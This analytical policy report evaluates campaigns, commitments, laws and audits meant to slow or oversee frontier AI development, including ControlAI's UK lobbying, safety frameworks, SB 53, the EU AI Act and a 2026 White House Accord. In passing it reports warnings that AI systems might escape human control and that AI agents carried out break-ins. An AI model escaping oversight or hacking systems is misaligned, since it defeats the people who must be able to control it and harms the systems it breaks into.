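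Later signatories had an easier decision because many colleagues had already signed, though the briefings may also have become more persuasive. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. The number then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and each new signature took less work. She describes the aim as making the problem common knowledge, and sees a public signature as a sign that a lawmaker understands the issue and wants others to know.

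Support plausibly spread from one lawmaker to another. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, argues from his experiments that legislators' positions are often linked, so changing one mind can change several. But a lawmaker who signs because a trusted colleague did may not have thought much about extinction, in which case the number of signatures overstates how many people the argument has convinced. García Martínez also mentions the spread of deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress as reasons for the growing interest.

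### Selection and the missing control group

ControlAI had no control group, so nobody can tell how many of its supporters signed because of a briefing. In Zelizer's experiment, which had one, briefed legislators cosponsored bills 41 times, but at the rate for unbriefed legislators, about 25 of those cosponsorships would have happened anyway.

Selection adds to the problem, because British lawmakers chose whether to meet ControlAI, whereas Zelizer chose at random which bills each legislator heard about. Lawmakers who accept an invitation to discuss human extinction probably take the idea more seriously than those who ignore it. Suppose ControlAI invites 1,000 lawmakers, 100 accept and 48 of them sign. If 30 of the 48 would have signed after reading the statement in an email, the meetings changed 18 decisions. The success rate also doesn't measure how the 900 who stayed away would respond,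 so the campaign can't expect to persuade half of Parliament just by holding more meetings.

ControlAI could measure its effect by listing lawmakers, inviting a random half first, and comparing how many lawmakers in each half sign, including those who decline the invitation, before inviting the rest. Introductions between colleagues would make the comparison less reliable, but it would still be much more informative than a conversion rate.

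The evidence is better for another part of the campaign, an online tool that helps people write to their representatives. *Call Your Legislator* reports an experiment in which constituents contacted randomly chosen Michigan state legislators about a bill, which substantially affected how those legislators voted. Such messages may work by showing legislators what voters want, which gives them a reason to act even if their view of the danger stays the same. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, but lgonza and the co-author estimate that these directly produced only 5 to 10 supporters.

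### Comparison with eight other campaigns

The same evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest and most efficient. Its two authors disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft.

The figures themselves give a more mixed picture. Three of the other campaigns are close enough to compare:

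| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on the European Union) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

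ControlAI gained supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour overall, but both gained MPs at the same rate. The other two campaigns gained MPs much faster. MPs matter most because the Commons can usually override the Lords.

Other differences favour ControlAI. It had about three people working on Parliament, and few politicians had heard of its subject. The People's Pledge began with 61% of the public already in favour of a referendum, and MPs could support the Big Ask by signing a parliamentary motion, which is a very small commitment. The evaluation also compared ControlAI with well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so keeping up with them is an achievement.

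The Big Ask, a campaign for a climate bill, is the most useful comparison for what happens after the signatures. The bill entered the government's programme 18 months after the campaign began and became law in 2008. But most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and about 200,000 people had written to their MPs.

### What the signatures led to in Parliament

ControlAI counts two House of Lords debates in January 2026 among its results. One was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. The other, on 8 January, began with a question from Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, who cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might escape human control. ControlAI may have made peers more willing to raise the subject, but the MI5 warning could have prompted Lord Fairfax's question without any campaign.

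On 18 March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment, NC12, to a government bill on cybersecurity. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties backed it. Computer Weekly described it as a "kill switch", because it would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened many lives, vital infrastructure or national security. It would also have required a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

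NC12 would have done little to slow a race even if it had passed. It dealt with systems that had already become dangerous, and developers could have gone on training and releasing models. Britain also depends almost entirely on American and Chinese models, so a minister could cut off their use in British data centres without stopping the companies that build them.

UK Parliament's page *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* still showed no decision on 3 June. The Commons held its last debate on the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reports that MPs voted on three amendments that day and rejected one of them, on reducing reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77. NC12 evidently did not become part of the bill, because members of the Lords later asked for much the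 same power. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed that power after AI agents carried out break-ins over the summer.

The government then proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment, of 19 October, as a way to help ministers learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that a new government clause, apparently the same one, would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such powers could matter more to developers than NC12 would have. The summer's break-ins are the more obvious cause of the amendment, but two years of briefings may have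 made MPs readier to respond to them.

Sobel had meanwhile introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without the government's help.

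The letter also drew fewer names from Westminster than the 93 on the milder statement in May, even though the Hugging Face incident happened in between. Some supporters may not have seen the letter in time, but others may believe the warning and still want Britain to compete. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would include both official recognition of the threat and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities.

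In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, credits the group's work with bringing about a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and two people from ControlAI. Both institutes have long warned about advanced AI. The hearings put the campaigners' case on the public record, but they do not show that the committee members accepted it.

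### Industry's access to ministers

British governments normally control a majority in the Commons and most of its timetable, so ministers matter much more than backbenchers. The AI industry has concentrated on ministers. In government records for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Google and Google DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department responsible for technology, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 combined.

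ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers, whose meetings the records don't cover, so these figures compare its weakest area with the industry's strongest. It also briefed the prime minister's office. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies that invest in Britain, and a meeting may have nothing to do with safety. But Schiff and Schiff compared their messages with a neutral email, and Zelizer's veterans' bills faced little organised opposition, so neither experiment shows how well a warning works on a minister who hears from the other side several times a week.

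### The Qiushi essay

Official language about the danger has also become stronger in China. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

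The essay is good evidence that the Party now allows this warning in its leading journal, but it doesn't show what changed. By November the journal's editors could have been responding to the summer's incidents, to Amodei's call for a slowdown or to advice from Chinese scientists. They may also have wanted to strengthen China's position in negotiations over global rules. The state newspaper Global Times attacked Amodei's proposal in September, but the government could have feared AI and still distrusted an American plan to slow it down.

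American officials can read the essay too, which makes it harder for them to argue that China's leaders have never considered the danger. If the two governments are in an assurance game, that could make each a little more willing to negotiate. But the essay contains no offer to slow down, and an American official who expects China to race could read it without changing their mind.

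## Whether commitments and laws change what developers release

Since 2023, policymakers worried about AI have asked developers for promises and passed laws, but most of the evidence on how developers responded concerns what companies published. Publishing a safety policy requires little of a company, while delaying a release can lose it customers, so a company may publish a policy without ever delaying a release.

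### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on what the models can do, and protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. There was no penalty for breaking a promise, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them.

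In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered these for each company using only documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

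Companies kept some promises much more often than others:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses of their models | 15 of 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
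| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 |

The promise that every company kept is one that also helps to sell models. Companies did worst on protecting weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies imply the lower figure.)

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might protect its weights well without disclosing how, and some of the sixteen companies hardly develop models. A pass can also mean little. For example, Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

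The commitments did not mention delaying, restricting or cancelling a release, so none of the 30 questions covers this. A company could have scored 100% and still released every model on schedule.

### The Seoul promise to hold models back

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies each promised to decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to publish a framework explaining how it would do this.

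When the frameworks were due, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept their promise. Twenty companies eventually signed. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still published no framework.

The twelve published frameworks vary widely in what they promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

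Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least half marks on who decides whether to release a model. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could check. Most frameworks also left pauses to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may consider".

Some developers weakened their promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that could double the speed of AI progress compared with 2020–2024, but the next version dropped the number and the dates. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can improve its practices while simplifying its public documents, but outsiders can't tell whether it has done so unless the company explains the changes.

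Grades for documents are also weak evidence of conduct. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. Those companies may be more careful, or they may find it easier to make promises they don't expect to have to keep.

The Seoul promise is hard to test because each company sets its own threshold, measures its own model and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. If no company admits to crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards, the promise never applies. Good evidence that it changes releases would be a company withholding a model because it failed a test chosen in advance, even though the model was ready to sell and rivals were about to match it.

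### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these promises into law. California's SB 53 covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, including when they use models internally. If they change the framework in an important way, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

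New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, by criteria they write and justify themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that signatories must also have outside evaluators assess their models, at least when they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when that paper came out, but the act still applies to models they offer in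 Europe.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| By the time of release | Publish a framework and a report on the model, including its risk assessments | Much the same | Assess and reduce risks; signatories of the code also send the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on the model |
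| After release | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report incidents within 72 hours | Keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| Power to keep a model off the market | None | None | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

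Only the European rules let officials remove a model from the market, and only the European fine is large for a leading developer. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in one quarter of 2026. At that rate, a $1 million fine equals about 20 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $800 million.

California's law also gives developers a reason to promise less. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains that compliance with a loosely worded commitment is open to interpretation unless someone first turns it into specific controls. For example, a reviewer can easily check whether a company tested its model every six months,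 but can hardly check whether it properly considered a pause.

The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against differing state rules, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an inconsistent and costly system.

### Evidence from 2026

A dispute in February 2026 showed that compliance can depend on how a framework is worded. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The watchdog that had tracked the Seoul promises accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied, because the framework required those protections only for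 models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The watchdog could not seek penalties itself, because only California's attorney general can do so under the law.

In June 2026, the federal government set up its own voluntary review of models before release. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing event because he disliked the draft and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Fortune (2026) suggests that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. The details were still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish them. While they stay secret, outsiders can't tell what the government tests or whether its findings have delayed a model.

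The clearest case of a written policy affecting a release is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI delayed and partly restricted after the model reached the "Critical" level in the company's framework. By then, California could also have fined OpenAI for breaking the framework. But Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were also trying to reassure governments and investors before selling shares to the public. OpenAI had also just dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Any one of these reasons could have been enough to make it restrict the model.

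### Separating the law from other causes

Comparing what developers did before and after a law can easily overstate the law's effect. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53, in a passage quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The legislators wanted to make the practice consistent and extend it to companies that lagged behind. If nearly every large developer now has a framework, most would have had one without the law.

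It is also hard to tell whether voluntary promises change what companies do. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the promises better. They recommend that companies report which actions they took only because of a commitment.

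The comparison can also make a law look harmful. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. It gave reasons other than fear of fines, and the dates alone can't show whether the law also played a part.

A better test would compare developers the law covers with developers it doesn't. Suppose that after SB 53, large developers increased their average testing time from four weeks to seven, while developers below the revenue threshold went from three weeks to five. Both groups experienced the same incidents and publicity, so the law would probably explain only about one week of the three-week increase. This estimate would be rough, because there are only a few large developers and they differ from small ones in many ways. Company records would help more, especially a release plan from before the law and a note of who changed the release date and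 why.

### The White House Accord

By September 2026 the leading developers had publicly supported slowing down, and the White House responded with another set of voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of oversight:

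- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team** makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
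- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord contains no penalties, though it says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the Accord as a step away from the government review that Trump had ordered in June.

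On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Specific requirements such as hiring an auditor by a set date make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. But a company can meet every deadline without changing any model's release date.

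### Auditing safety without limiting speed

Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race, because each developer can still devote as much computing power to capability research as it likes. In his model of three racing developers, an audit doesn't reduce the reward for finishing first or make a developer take into account the danger that its speed creates for others.

Audits could still make the race safer by pushing developers to devote a larger share of their computing power to safety research. In the model, if all three raised that share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But they would also put all their remaining computing power into capability research, leaving none for customers, because greater safety makes haste less dangerous. With the same share for safety and a common limit on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

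Developers also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. If it became 50% more productive and developers kept to their old research share, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. Because they speed up instead, it falls only to 59%, and they lose a third of the benefit.

These results are a good argument against treating the Accord as a way to slow down, but a weaker one against the Accord itself. If audits could really make developers spend five times as much on safety, the resulting drop of 21 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe would be a major achievement. The model also leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a problem that takes weeks to fix, which might delay a release if the company kept its promise to fix it.

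Defenders of audits can also reply that a limit on speed would need auditors to enforce it. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company and the government would cap that risk. The Accord supplies assessors but no cap, and building up their skills and access now could make a cap practical sooner. Gan answers that turning the Accord's four layers into law would still leave each company free to choose its speed unless legislators added a limit.

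For a speed limit to work, auditors would also have to find out how much computing power a company uses for research and how early its staff start using a new model. They may never learn this if they check only whether safety controls work. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results.

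Assessors may also lack independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that those who rely on a developer for access may soften their conclusions. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded contained a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. METR's agreement with Anthropic in October 2026 improved on this, but the Accord doesn't require other companies to offer similar terms.

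### The cryptography warning

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic warned the US government about a danger that it could confirm. While testing models they had not yet released, each had found flaws in some of the cryptography that keeps the internet secure. On 2 December the National Security Agency announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some systems in current use, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The agency urged organisations to adopt newer encryption standards, but said with two other agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

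The NSA had also reportedly asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The heise article *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says the agency wanted them to leave such work to small, defined teams that coordinate closely with it. The article also quotes Ollie Whitehouse, a British cybersecurity official, as saying the discovery was new and valid.

In a joint statement on 5 December, published by OpenAI, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. But they announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic,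 OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this to mean that the research was continuing.

Anthropic had been less secretive in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on two cryptographic methods. But those attacks did not affect any system in use, so Anthropic may have become more secretive because the later findings were more serious, regardless of what the government asked. The companies also say they consulted officials closely on what to disclose.

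Nobody involved seems to have doubted the danger, so this case is a useful test of what happens once people believe a warning. The government encouraged others to strengthen their defences and the developers protected the information, but neither announced a halt to the work that had produced it. The companies have a reasonable case for continuing, because early discovery gives defenders time. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to safer encryption in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule. The same argument is much weaker for releasing a model that might escape control, because there may be no better defence ready to adopt.

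### A lawsuit based on the developers' own warnings

Courts could restrict developers even if legislators don't. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite company leaders' public warnings that AI could threaten humanity, and companies that have given such warnings will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

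The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. The main one lets private plaintiffs seek a court order or the return of money they lost, but not damages. Winning would therefore stop the companies instead of making them pay for the risks they create. Judges may hesitate to halt an entire line of research over a harm that has not happened, especially when legislators have chosen to require only frameworks and reports.

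Other kinds of lawsuit could make developers pay after an accident, and a record of warnings could help victims show that a company knew the risk. That prospect might lead developers to test for longer, but it could also lead executives to stop talking about the danger in public. Rivals and legislators would then know less about what those executives believe.
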